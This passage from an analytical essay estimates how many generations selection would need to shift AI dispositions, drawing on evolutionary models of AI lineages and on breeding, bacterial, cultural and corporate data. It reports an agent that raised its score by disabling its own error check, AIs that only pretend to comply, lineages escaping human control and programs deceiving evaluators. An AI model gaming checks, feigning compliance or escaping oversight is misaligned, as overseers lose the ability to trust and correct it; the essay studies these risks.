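| Inherited learning | 22 | 11 years | 22 days |
| Search with one variant | 6.2 | 3 years | 6 days |
| Search with ten variants | 3.9 | 2 years | 4 days |

Each figure depends on inputs that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration. The size of the jump in p determines the adapted lineage's advantage. If p had moved from 0.5 to 0.6, the advantage would have been about 2 per cent, and selection alone would have taken roughly four times as long. The starting share of adapted individuals matters almost as much. If one individual in ten had already adapted, the same calculation gives about 60 generations instead of 145.

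Lo and Zhao set λ at 0.1, so learning closes a tenth of the gap in each generation. λ combines how much an individual can learn with how faithfully it passes on what it learned. With λ at 0.01, the learning population needs 223 generations, more than selection alone needs. Slow learning makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection before it has finished. In the long run, learning beats selection in this example only if λ is above about 0.078.

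The search results rest on the much more generous assumption that no variant ever moves in the wrong direction. With ρ at 0.5, a single variant closes a quarter of the gap on average. A single variant has no rivals, so competition between variants cannot explain the drop from 22 generations to 6.2. Learning alone would be just as fast in the long run if λ were about 0.34. With one variant, the model's "agent-directed evolution" is therefore just directed change by a competent designer. A designer whose changes sometimes made matters worse would take longer.

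Adding variants introduces competition, but each additional variant helps less than the last. Five variants cut the time to 4.1 generations, and twenty cut it to about 3.7. No number of variants could cut it below three, because even the luckiest attempt closes only half the gap.

Extra variants can also make each generation longer. If variants are tested one after another, and each test adds 5 per cent to the length of a generation, selection finishes sooner with five variants than with one or twenty. Testing in parallel avoids this delay. Lo and Zhao's example is a system of roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that, by the company's account, found a proposed solution to a famous problem about fluid flow in 88 hours. Those agents were searching among ideas, building on one another's findings about a single problem, and such a search need not change any model's dispositions.

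### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator aims at the wrong value of f. The agent approaches this value as fast as it would have approached the right one, and its measured performance keeps improving. But its true regret settles above zero, and creating more variants only gets it there sooner. Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, where a self-modifying agent raised its score by disabling the check meant to catch its errors.

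Selection can correct the mistake, because it acts on the offspring individuals actually leave, regardless of the evaluator's judgment. But this may take a very long time. Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.5, the best value is 0.6, and the other inputs stay the same. The agent gets most of the way to 0.5 in about six generations. A lineage adapted to 0.6 then has an advantage of only about 2 per cent. If it starts as one in 10,000 of the population, it needs roughly 450 generations to become as common as its competitor.

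In this model, the "right" behaviour is whatever leaves the most offspring, which may not be what people want. If buyers prefer flattering tutors, flattery counts as right, and a developer who trains for honest answers has the wrong target. Even so, training makes the developer's tutors honest within a few generations, while a rare flattering rival with a 2 per cent advantage takes hundreds of generations to catch up. A larger advantage, or a rival that is already common, would shorten that time considerably.

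### How long selection takes when human control ends

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) deals more directly with harmful dispositions. The individuals in its model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power, and instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more instances. Instances inherit a probability of acting in the aligned way, which Lo and Zhao call the aligned share.

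Selection can preserve helpfulness to humans even though helping reduces an AI's number of offspring. Instances of one lineage can fail together, for example through a fault in the weights they share. If people then restart mainly the instances that have helped them, helping makes the lineage more likely to recover. When people can identify helpful instances perfectly and AIs cannot restart themselves, selection favours an aligned share of p/c, where p is now the chance of a shared failure in each generation and c is the proportional reduction in offspring from helping. If p is 5 per cent and c is 10 per cent, the aligned share is one half. Benefiting humanity in general gives a lineage no such advantage, because it helps competing lineages just as much.

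The model also allows people to reward helpful instances in ordinary times, much as Cowen wanted. If the extra reward for helping covers its cost, selection favours full alignment. However, human restoration becomes less valuable to AIs as they get better at restoring themselves. With a 2 per cent chance of failure, a 10 per cent cost and no rewards, selection favours no alignment once the AIs' capacity to restore themselves reaches about a fifth of what humans provide.

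These results concern what selection favours eventually. To find out how soon, Lo and Zhao derive a lower limit on the average time that a favoured type needs to overtake a rival:

expected generations ≥ ln(1/z₀) / difference in growth rates

Here z₀ is the favoured type's starting number divided by the rival's. In the example with a 5 per cent chance of failure, a lineage that is aligned half the time grows about 1 per cent faster per generation than one that is aligned a quarter of the time. If the first lineage starts with one instance for every hundred of the rival's, it needs at least 461 generations on average to equal the rival in number.

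The paper also simulates what happens when human control ends. The population starts with 101 types in equal numbers, with aligned shares evenly spaced from 0 to 1. For 40 generations, people cut the offspring of self-directed actions by 30 per cent and give extra resources to instances they favour. Then both the penalty and the reward stop, leaving only help after failures. Lo and Zhao ran the simulation with three sets of inputs, for which selection in the long run favours aligned shares of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38.

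The median time for the population to come within 0.05 of the favoured type ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Looking only at the first 50 generations would give a much too favourable picture. During that period, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 in every case, although one population was heading towards 0.20, below the one-third required for human survival in this example's model.

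Another calculation in the same paper seems to contradict this slow pace. It assumes that people restart helpful and self-directed instances indiscriminately, that helping reduces reproduction by 5 per cent, and that failures are rare. A fully aligned type then leaves 0.95 times as many offspring as a fully self-directed one in each normal generation. After 50 generations, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, of its starting value. If the two types began in equal numbers, the aligned type would then make up about 7 per cent of the total.

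The two results are consistent because their starting populations and end points differ. The figure of 0.077 measures how much the ratio between the two most extreme types changes, whatever that ratio was at first. In the simulation, 40 generations of control have made the self-directed types extremely rare. The 30 per cent penalty by itself would multiply a fully self-directed type's relative numbers by 0.7⁴⁰, which is less than one in a million. At 5 per cent per generation, recovering from that decline takes about 280 generations.

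After control ends in the simulation, people still favour helpful instances when they restart failed ones, so selection favours a mixture of behaviours. The last part of the approach to that mixture is also slow, because types close to it hardly differ in growth. In the earlier example, where the best aligned share is 0.5, a type with a share of 0.55 grows only about 0.025 per cent more slowly per generation than the best type, which is about 1/200 of the difference behind the figure of 0.077.

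| Result | Generations | With six-month generations | With one-day generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned type falls to 0.077 of its former relative abundance | 50 | 25 years | 50 days |
| Favoured type overtakes a rival 100 times as common, with a 1 per cent advantage (minimum average time) | 461 | 230 years | 15 months |
| Population comes close to the favoured type after control ends (range of medians) | 600 to 2,200 | 300 to 1,100 years | 20 months to 6 years |

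How many generations a harmful type takes to dominate after control ends therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly people have removed it. A few dozen may be enough if it is still common when control ends, but with the same advantage it takes hundreds if it is down to one in a million.

### Penalties and pretended compliance

Control can also favour the wrong types while it lasts. Lo and Zhao describe a case in which real compliance reduces an AI's offspring by 10 per cent and evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of instances. Some types merely look compliant, which reduces their offspring by 15 per cent, and others escape human control altogether, which reduces theirs by 20 per cent. Real compliance wins only if the penalty for apparent self-direction is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty leaves self-directed AIs with more offspring than compliant ones. Above that range, AIs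 that pretend to comply do better than those that really do, because the compliant type is sometimes wrongly penalised in addition to its 10 per cent loss.

The number of generations these effects take depends on which types are competing. With a 30 per cent penalty, the spread formula gives about 51 generations for the compliant type to grow from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population against openly self-directed rivals. The same growth takes about 344 generations against types that only pretend to comply. Over eight generations, the ratio of real to pretended compliance would rise by a factor of only 1.24. A short period of selection can remove openly misbehaving AIs but would leave most pretenders in place.

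### Programs that design their successors

A mutation usually changes a genome slightly and at random, and a later mutation can often reverse it. By contrast, Harris argues that an AI that writes its own successor may change so much in a single generation that parent and offspring have little in common.

One generation of redesign can therefore achieve more than many generations of mutation. A designer can change several parts at once, including parts that would stop working if only one of them changed. Selection on single mutations gets stuck in that situation no matter how many generations pass, as it did in Peck and Waxman's example. A designer can also aim for an improvement instead of waiting for one to appear by chance. The gain depends on the designer's skill, and a bad redesign can undo in one generation what earlier generations built up.

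Harris represents this kind of evolution as an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. No branch leads back to an earlier program. A terabyte of memory leaves ample room for such a tree, since the number of different programs that fit in it has more than two trillion digits, although hardly any would do anything useful. People do not control which successors a program proposes, but they do set its fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants receive.

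Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest tree, every program designs exactly one successor, so there are no variants to select between. If each successor is worse than its parent, fitness can fall towards zero. Developers do not normally keep funding systems that get worse, but they might if no alternative existed or if they expected an improvement later.

Even with many branches, whether a program has descendants in the long run depends on the average factor by which its line multiplies per generation over the very long term, not on its immediate fitness. Harris calls this factor the lineage exponent. For example, program A might have a fitness of 3 and descendants that all have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants that all have 1.5. A's line is three times as large after one generation, but B's overtakes it in the fifth. A company that always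 chose the best current model could therefore discard the better ancestor.

Harris adds a condition he calls η-locking to guarantee that fitness rises. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest level that the tree allows. The locked copies preserve good designs, however badly the other successors turn out. Average fitness can fluctuate forever under the weaker condition that every program has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself.

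AI developers can meet part of the locking condition by keeping a successful model's weights and continuing to run them. But the theorem establishes only where fitness ends up, not how many generations that takes. Someone or something must first discover the better design. After that, a locked design with a 10 per cent advantage over another still needs the 96 rounds calculated earlier to grow from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population.

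Harris also considers programs whose fitness is the sum of their real ability and what they gain by deceiving human evaluators, and finds that selection favours both. Because human evaluators can be deceived, he suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. That would remove one source of error, but a precise test can still measure the wrong thing, as in Lo and Zhao's model of a mistaken target. Real reproductive success eventually corrects the evaluator in their model, but nothing inside Harris's model does, because the evaluator's decision determines reproductive success.

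A population whose average fitness converges to a high level is not necessarily safe either. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, the harm from even a tiny and shrinking share of such programs could outweigh the benefits of all the others. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, and his programs cannot change how they design successors in response to what other AIs or people do. He presents the model as a first attempt.

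### The inputs behind the generation counts

None of these papers forecasts how quickly real AI systems will change. In the coevolution paper, Lo and Zhao call their thresholds "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". They know of no record of events for estimating how often whole lineages would fail together. They tried 400,000 combinations of inputs from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4 per cent of the combinations, but in 99.7 per cent when they made four of the ranges more favourable at once. They warn against reading either figure as a probability. The 145, 22 and 6.2 generations in the adaptation paper are also numerical illustrations, and Harris estimates no inputs.

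The models also define a generation differently. In the coevolution paper, it is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 cycles fit into one human generation. At that pace, the 600 to 2,200 generations after control ends would take 150 to 2,200 years. The adaptation paper counts cycles in which a model or agent improves, and Harris counts rounds of design. Neither gives a length for the cycle.

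Shortening a generation would also change the other inputs, because penalties, failure rates and learning rates all apply per generation. The one-day columns in the tables therefore probably overstate the speed of change. A 5 per cent chance of failure every six months is about 0.03 per cent per day. If the penalty for helping humans stayed at 10 per cent per generation, switching to daily generations would cut the aligned share that selection favours from one half to about 0.3 per cent. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that this result depends on how a generation is defined. Similarly, a model that closes a tenth of its gap in six months of training would not necessarily close another tenth every day.

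All three models assume populations large enough that chance differences in which individuals leave copies average out. The coevolution paper reaches that size by counting instances, but extra instances of a model add no new variants. In a population of ten frontier models, any type that exists makes up at least a tenth, not one ten-thousandth, and selection can't act on a type until someone creates it. Starting from a tenth, selection alone would need about 60 generations in Lo and Zhao's example, or 30 years at six months each, if chance did not remove the type first. Inherited learning would still take about 22 generations, because its speed hardly depends on how common the favoured type is at the start.

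## How fast selection has worked in organisms, cultures and firms

The mathematical models use illustrative inputs, so their generation counts need checking against observed changes in real populations. Breeders and biologists have counted generations of selection directly, in one case for more than a century. There is less data on human groups and companies, but it gives some idea of how slow selection is when it depends on groups dying out.

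### Foxes and maize: strong selection on existing variation

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes solely for tameness, to test whether this would produce the physical changes seen in dogs and other domestic animals. He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first 40 years. Every month, from the age of one month to six or seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. The team scored the foxes for tameness when they reached sexual maturity, and in the later years typically bred only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. Nobody trained the foxes, so any lasting gain in tameness had to be inherited.

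By the sixth generation, some fox pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters, and the team added a new top class for them, the "domesticated elite". The elite made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent of the population after 30 to 35 generations. A fox generation takes a little over a year.

The foxes changed quickly, but more slowly than the breeder's equation predicts. Trut's group found that genes account for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes react to people. Given that heritability and the share of foxes chosen to breed, average tameness should rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, the growing share of elite pups implies a rise of only about 0.05 per generation between the tenth and the twentieth, and less than 0.1 after that.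 The comparison is rough because the breeding shares are for the later years and the elite class may not measure the same thing as the defensive reaction. The team also crossed its foxes with others from commercial farms to limit inbreeding, which probably brought back some of the genes it was selecting against. Even so, multiplying one round's predicted response by the number of rounds can greatly overstate the total.

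Belyaev's foxes also had a head start. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where two breeders opened the first fox farm in 1887. Wild foxes rarely bred in captivity, and experts of the time thought that docile ones bred better. Photographs from the 1920s show farm foxes that were already friendly. A Canadian promoter of the industry supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia in 1928, and Belyaev later preferred exceptionally calm animals as founders. The foxes may therefore have been bred in captivity for as many as 70 generations before his experiment began.

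Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev was selecting among differences already present in the population, which would explain why behaviour changed within about ten generations. Other experiments fit this explanation. Dog breeders who started with nervous founders changed their dogs' behaviour within three generations, and Belyaev's rats, which came from a population living close to people, changed within 13. When he tried wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

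Trut also reported other changes, such as white patches on the coat from the eighth to tenth generations and, later, floppy ears and curled tails. If selecting for one disposition reliably brought many other traits with it, that would matter for AI too. But Lord and colleagues found that the Canadian foxes already had most of these traits decades before the experiment. White patches did become more common, at 12 per cent of the selected foxes against 1 per cent of the unselected, but nobody had shown that the tamer individuals were the ones that had them. Both populations were also small enough for chance to produce large genetic differences between them. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but objects that the criteria for counting a trait as part of domestication were too strict. Neither side denies that the selected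 foxes became tamer.

The best record of the effects of selection over more generations comes from maize. In 1896 the Illinois Experiment Station analysed 163 ears of a single variety, whose oil content ranged from 3.84 to 6.02 per cent and averaged 4.70. The station planted the 24 oiliest ears in one plot and 12 of the least oily in another, then repeated the selection in every crop. Smith (1908), in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding*, reports that after ten generations the high line averaged 7.37 per cent oil and the low line 2.66 per cent, both outside the range of the original 163 ears.

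This could have happened without new mutations. Maize plants exchange pollen, so an ear can combine genes for high oil that were previously scattered across many plants.

The station continued the selection for more than a century, keeping about one ear in five for most of that time. The high line reached roughly 20 per cent oil after 100 generations. Figures in *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) imply that the original ears had a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. The high line therefore moved by more than six standard deviations in ten generations and nearly 40 in 100, far more than the 17.5 in the invented case of 1,000 variants.

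Heritability, measured as the share of the chosen ears' lead that reappeared in the next crop, fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. The high line still gained 0.16 percentage points per generation, down from 0.22 initially. By the breeder's equation, the chosen ears must have led the average by about 0.4 points early on and about 2 points later. The larger lead was possible because the spread between ears had grown along with the average. The low line, which was approaching zero, stopped falling by about generation 76.

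Biologists still disagree about why the response lasted so long. Dudley favours an explanation based on many genes, each with a small effect, whose high-oil versions were uncommon at the start. By one estimate, 69 such factors separated the high and low lines after 90 generations, and only about a fifth of the copies in the original plants were the high-oil version. The review *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* cites a later analysis that found at least 50 regions of the genome involved, none accounting for more than 2 per cent of the difference. Others think new mutations must have helped. Interactions between genes may also have contributed, because a gene that makes no difference in the original plants may start to matter once selection has changed the others. The environment also played a part, since the gain per generation in a parallel line selected for high protein nearly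 doubled after the station began adding nitrogen fertiliser.

*Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* reports that Chinese breeders made a new maize population from 12 inbred lines and raised its oil content from 4.71 to 15.55 per cent in 18 cycles of selection, far fewer than the hundred generations of the Illinois experiment. The gain was 0.6 percentage points per cycle, more than twice the early Illinois rate. Different starting material and breeding methods can evidently change the number of generations needed several-fold.

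Maize also provides firmer evidence of side effects than the foxes do. Between generations 65 and 100, oil in the high line rose from 16.1 to 22.4 per cent, while starch fell from 43.5 to 33.6 per cent. Smith had already noticed that selecting for protein seemed to reduce yield.

### Finches: selection that changes direction

Unlike nature or a market, breeders select by the same criterion for decades. The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant began ringing and measuring finches on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, in 1973. Almost no rain fell there between March 1976 and January 1978. Of 640 ringed medium ground finches alive at the start of the drought, 97 survived, or 15 per cent. The small seeds ran out first, and large birds with deep beaks could crack the large, hard ones that remained.

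Grant (1992), in *Systematics and micro-evolution*, compared the birds' response with the breeder's equation. Body size had a heritability of about 0.75, and the equation predicted that the next generation would be larger by 0.40 standard deviations. The birds that hatched in 1978 were larger by 0.36. The prediction was close, and it covered a single round of selection, unlike the long fox experiment. The physical change was small, with beaks about 4 per cent deeper.

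The direction of selection then reversed. Very heavy rain in 1982 and 1983 altered the food supply, and small birds survived better than large ones during the dry period that followed. The next generation was smaller again. In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, Grant and Grant (2002) found selection on this species' body size about once every three years. Selection on its size traits acted in each direction equally often. A generation of these finches takes about 4.5 years, so the study covered fewer than seven generations. It recorded eight statistically significant evolutionary changes in the species, but nobody could have predicted at the start what the birds' final size and beak shape would be. The drought was exceptional, and most selection was far weaker, with a median strength of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations.

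The finches also show that a trait can spread while selection acts against it. Among birds of the same weight and beak depth, those with narrower beaks survived the drought better. But larger birds have wider beaks, and size mattered more, so the survivors had wider beaks than the birds that died. Similarly, users might prefer the less flattering of two otherwise equal tutors and still end up with more flattery if the most capable tutors also flattered more.

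Grant used the drought to estimate how long larger changes would take. Coexisting species of ground finch differ by at least 15 per cent in some beak dimension, and four such droughts could change beak depth by that much. When he included several traits and their correlations, he found that turning the medium ground finch into its larger relative would take about 20 droughts. Turning it into the cactus finch would take well over 100, because the cactus finch has different proportions and changing proportions works against the correlations between traits. At one severe drought per century, the first change would take about 2,000 years and the second about 13,000.

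### Bacteria: waiting for a new ability

All these animals and plants began with plenty of variation, but the microbiologist Richard Lenski started an experiment in 1988 with almost none. He founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain, so nearly every improvement had to come from a new mutation. Each day his team moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. Even at its daily low point, each population contains millions of cells.

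Lenski and colleagues (1991), in *Long-Term Experimental Evolution in Escherichia coli*, measured fitness by letting evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor. After 2,000 generations, which took less than a year, the evolved bacteria grew about 37 per cent faster than the ancestor. *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) reported an advantage of about 70 per cent after 50,000 generations and more than 20 years, so more than half of the improvement came in the first 4 per cent of the generations.

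The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved a way to use it. One had done so by about generation 31,500, some 15 years into the experiment. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008) reports how Blount, Borland and Lenski tested whether this was a single lucky mutation. They revived frozen bacteria from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among a further 9 trillion descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. Apparently, at least one earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve, without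 itself allowing the bacteria to use citrate.

However, this ability can evolve in far fewer than 31,500 generations. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, kept bacteria for long periods in conditions where citrate was the main food left. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations and others in up to about 100. In Lenski's flasks, a bacterium that used citrate poorly could benefit only during the hours between the glucose running out and the next transfer. The bacteria also had the gene for bringing citrate into the cell from the start, but it was inactive in the presence of oxygen. The decisive mutation placed a copy of the gene beside a switch that works when oxygen is present.

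The number of generations needed depends heavily on what the population already contains. If a trait already varies and selection is strong, one generation can produce a measurable shift and about ten can produce an obvious one. Improvements that required new mutations took hundreds or thousands of generations in Lenski's populations, even with millions of cells in each. An ability that needs several changes, some of them useless by themselves, may take tens of thousands of generations or never appear. Citrate use is an intermediate case, since much of the machinery was already in place and the missing step appeared quickly under stronger selection. For AI models, dispositions present in the training text are like the foxes' tameness. A disposition that no existing model has even in part would be more like citrate use, if unplanned variation were its only source.

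### Human groups: replacement and imitation

Cultural practices can spread much as genes do when groups with better practices outlast their neighbours. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' reports from New Guinea to estimate how fast this could happen. Small groups there often fought, and the losing group sometimes broke up. Its survivors usually fled and joined other groups, so a group could go extinct without most of its members dying. Extinction was common, reaching about 31 per cent of groups per human generation in the most extreme estimate. Even so, Soltis and colleagues concluded that a practice that benefits the group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

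The spread formula gives a similar answer. Suppose that only groups without the practice die out, 10 per cent of them do so in each 25-year generation, and the surviving groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The practice then takes about 42 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, to spread from a tenth of the groups to nine-tenths. If 20 per cent die out per generation, it takes about 20 generations, or 500 years. Both figures underestimate the time, because real groups also die out from bad luck and other causes unrelated to the practice.

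Imitation is faster because no group has to die out. A group that sees a neighbour prosper can adopt the neighbour's practice within a season, and dozens of groups can copy the same neighbour at once. An imitating group can also copy a single practice, whereas a conquering group brings all its customs, good and bad. For example, in *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities*, Ryan and Gross (1943) interviewed 259 farmers and found that all but two had adopted hybrid maize between 1928 and 1941. For a practice to go from about 1 per cent of farmers to 99 per cent in 13 seasons, its odds have to double every season, which corresponds to the twofold advantage that took 13 rounds in the earlier table. The new seed would have taken far longer to spread if it had relied only on the failure of farms that didn't use it.

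Selection explains only part of that speed. The farmers judged the seed for themselves and salesmen promoted it, so some of the change was deliberate. Imitators can also copy a successful neighbour's irrelevant habits, or copy a useful practice badly.

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared cultural and biological change more broadly, using measurements of archaeological objects, such as pottery, and of animals' bodies. It expressed rates in darwins, where one darwin is a change by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years. Such comparisons can easily mislead because measured rates fall as the interval grows. For example, a 4 per cent change in the finches' beak depth over two years is a rate of about 20,000 darwins, but if the same 4 per cent were the net change after a thousand years of reversals, the rate would be 39.

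Perreault found that culture changed roughly 50 times as fast as animal bodies, after allowing for the length of the interval over which change was measured. Culture was still faster after he allowed for differences in generation time. These rates cover change from any cause, including invention and deliberate redesign, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from unequal copying. The factor of 50 is therefore not an estimate of the speed of selection on cultural traits or on AI.

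### Companies

Companies die much more often than most human groups. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. In every sector, about half of any set of companies disappeared within a decade, or about 7 per cent a year, which seems like plenty of turnover for selection.

Geoffrey West, who co-wrote the paper, writes in his book *Scale* (2017) that only about 9 per cent of the companies that disappeared had gone bankrupt or into liquidation, while about 45 per cent had merged or been bought. Bankruptcy and liquidation therefore removed only about 0.6 per cent of listed companies a year. An acquired company's practices may survive in the buyer, or may be the reason it was bought.

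Suppose a bad practice doubles a company's risk of bankruptcy, and new companies adopt each practice in proportion to how many survivors have it. If half the companies have the bad practice and the average risk is 0.6 per cent a year, the ratio of companies with the better practice to those with the bad one grows by about 0.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the better practice would take nearly 700 years to spread from 20 per cent of companies to 80 per cent. If the bad practice doubled the risk of a company disappearing for any reason, the same change would take about 60 years.

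Daepp and colleagues also found that a company's chance of disappearing hardly depended on its age. This counts against the idea that market exit steadily filters out badly run firms. If half of all companies were permanently twice as likely to disappear as the rest, the fragile half would go first, and the yearly death rate would fall from 7 per cent to about 5.5 per cent among the companies left after 30 years. A constant rate suggests that companies do not differ much in lasting robustness, or that any advantage survivors have wears off as they age. Either would limit how much selection can do, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about evolution among firms. The data leave out private companies and start-ups that never reached the stock market, where failure may be more selective.

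### The cases compared

| Case | Variants and share kept | Generations | Calendar time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox tameness | 130 founders; later about 5% of males and 20% of females bred | 10; then 30 to 35 in all | Just over 10 years; 40 years | Elite class reaches 18%; then 70 to 80% |
| Maize oil | 163 ears at first; later about one in five | 10; then 100 | 10 years; about a century | 4.7% to 7.4%; then about 20% |
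| Finches in drought | 640 birds, of which 15% survived | 1 | 2 years | 0.36 standard deviations larger |
| Bacterial fitness | 12 populations of millions of cells; 1% carried over daily | 2,000 | Under a year | 37% gain |
| Bacterial use of citrate | The same 12 populations | About 31,500 | 15 years | New ability in one population |
| Group replacement, New Guinea | Small groups in several regions; up to about 31% lost per generation | 20 to 40 | 500 to 1,000 years | One practice spreads (estimate) |
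| Imitation, Iowa | 259 farmers | About 13 seasons | 13 years | Hybrid seed goes from rare to nearly universal |
| Listed companies | More than 25,000; about 7% lost a year | No clear equivalent | 10 years | Half disappear; survivors' death rate hardly falls |

The speed at which selection can shift existing traits is the finding that carries over most directly to AI. A developer that trains several candidates and builds on one selects about as strictly as the fox breeders did. If the candidates differ in a disposition that strongly affects the choice, and successors inherit it, a few rounds could be enough to shift it. Side effects like the loss of starch in maize also carry over, because any measure that a developer or customer selects on will be correlated with others.

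The breeders' reliability carries over less well to AI models. By Trut's count, the fox experiment used some 45,000 animals, well over a thousand per generation, and the Illinois station kept a dozen or more ears each year instead of only the best one. Both also selected on one criterion for decades. Buyers of AI models weigh many qualities at once and change their minds, so selection among models is probably more like selection among the finches than among the foxes. It may be strong in some rounds and then weaken or reverse. If so, ten generations can include a good deal of selection but produce little net change.

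The maize lines moved beyond their founders' range because their genes mixed, which the weights of separately trained models do not normally do. Adaptation in Lenski's bacteria depended on enormous numbers of cells, each of which could mutate, and running more instances of one model does not provide a similar source of variation.

The slow pace of group replacement matters for AI developers only if practices spread mainly through companies failing. Since rivals also imitate one another, the Iowa farmers are probably a better guide than the New Guinea groups or the listed companies. But a rival can copy only what it can learn about, and the grading practice that produced a chatbot's flattering tone may stay secret for years even though any user can see the tone.

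## How often frontier models are released and what they inherit

Fox and maize breeders know how many generations they have selected because they keep records. The closest public record for frontier models is their release dates. A count of releases needs to be adjusted down because some releases are not generations, and up because it omits any selection inside companies.

### Developers and releases

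Three to five companies compete at the frontier, depending on whether Meta and xAI are counted alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The latter three have all led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from more than 50 tests and is compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. In spring 2026 the top score was 161, with Meta's best model about 7 points behind and xAI's about 12. Twelve points is slightly more than OpenAI gained between August 2025 and April 2026.

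The table starts from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It counts the later models that each company released as its most capable, and leaves out cheaper editions and versions that differ only in spending longer on each answer.

| Developer | Flagships since GPT-4 | Median gap | Models counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 | About 10 weeks | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
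| Anthropic | 17 | About 11 weeks | Claude 2, 2.1, 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet (two versions), 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
| Google | 9 | About 5 months | PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 4 Argon, 4 Carbon |

The dates come from company announcements and Epoch's table, and run to early December 2026. A different definition of a flagship could change each total by two or three. Google's releases are so unevenly spaced that its median gap is less informative than the other two.

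Some totals are larger. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, counts 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026, up to 18 November. Many of these were released alongside other models rather than as their successors. In July, for instance, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna.

### Why a change of leader is not a generation

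GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, counting Claude 3 Opus's rise, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

A model can take first place without descending from the previous leader, so 17 leaders in 28 months are not 17 generations. Claude 3 Opus did not descend from GPT-4, and Anthropic's next model would have descended from Anthropic's earlier ones whichever company was ahead.

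The lead often passed between models from the same company. On the scores in Epoch's table, it went from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and then to GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Four of those six changes were from one OpenAI model to another. GPT-5 Pro, which gives GPT-5 more computing power per answer, took the lead by half a point, far less than the margin of error.

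Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and it periodically recalculates old scores. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Epoch's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, so it no longer shows that change of leader.

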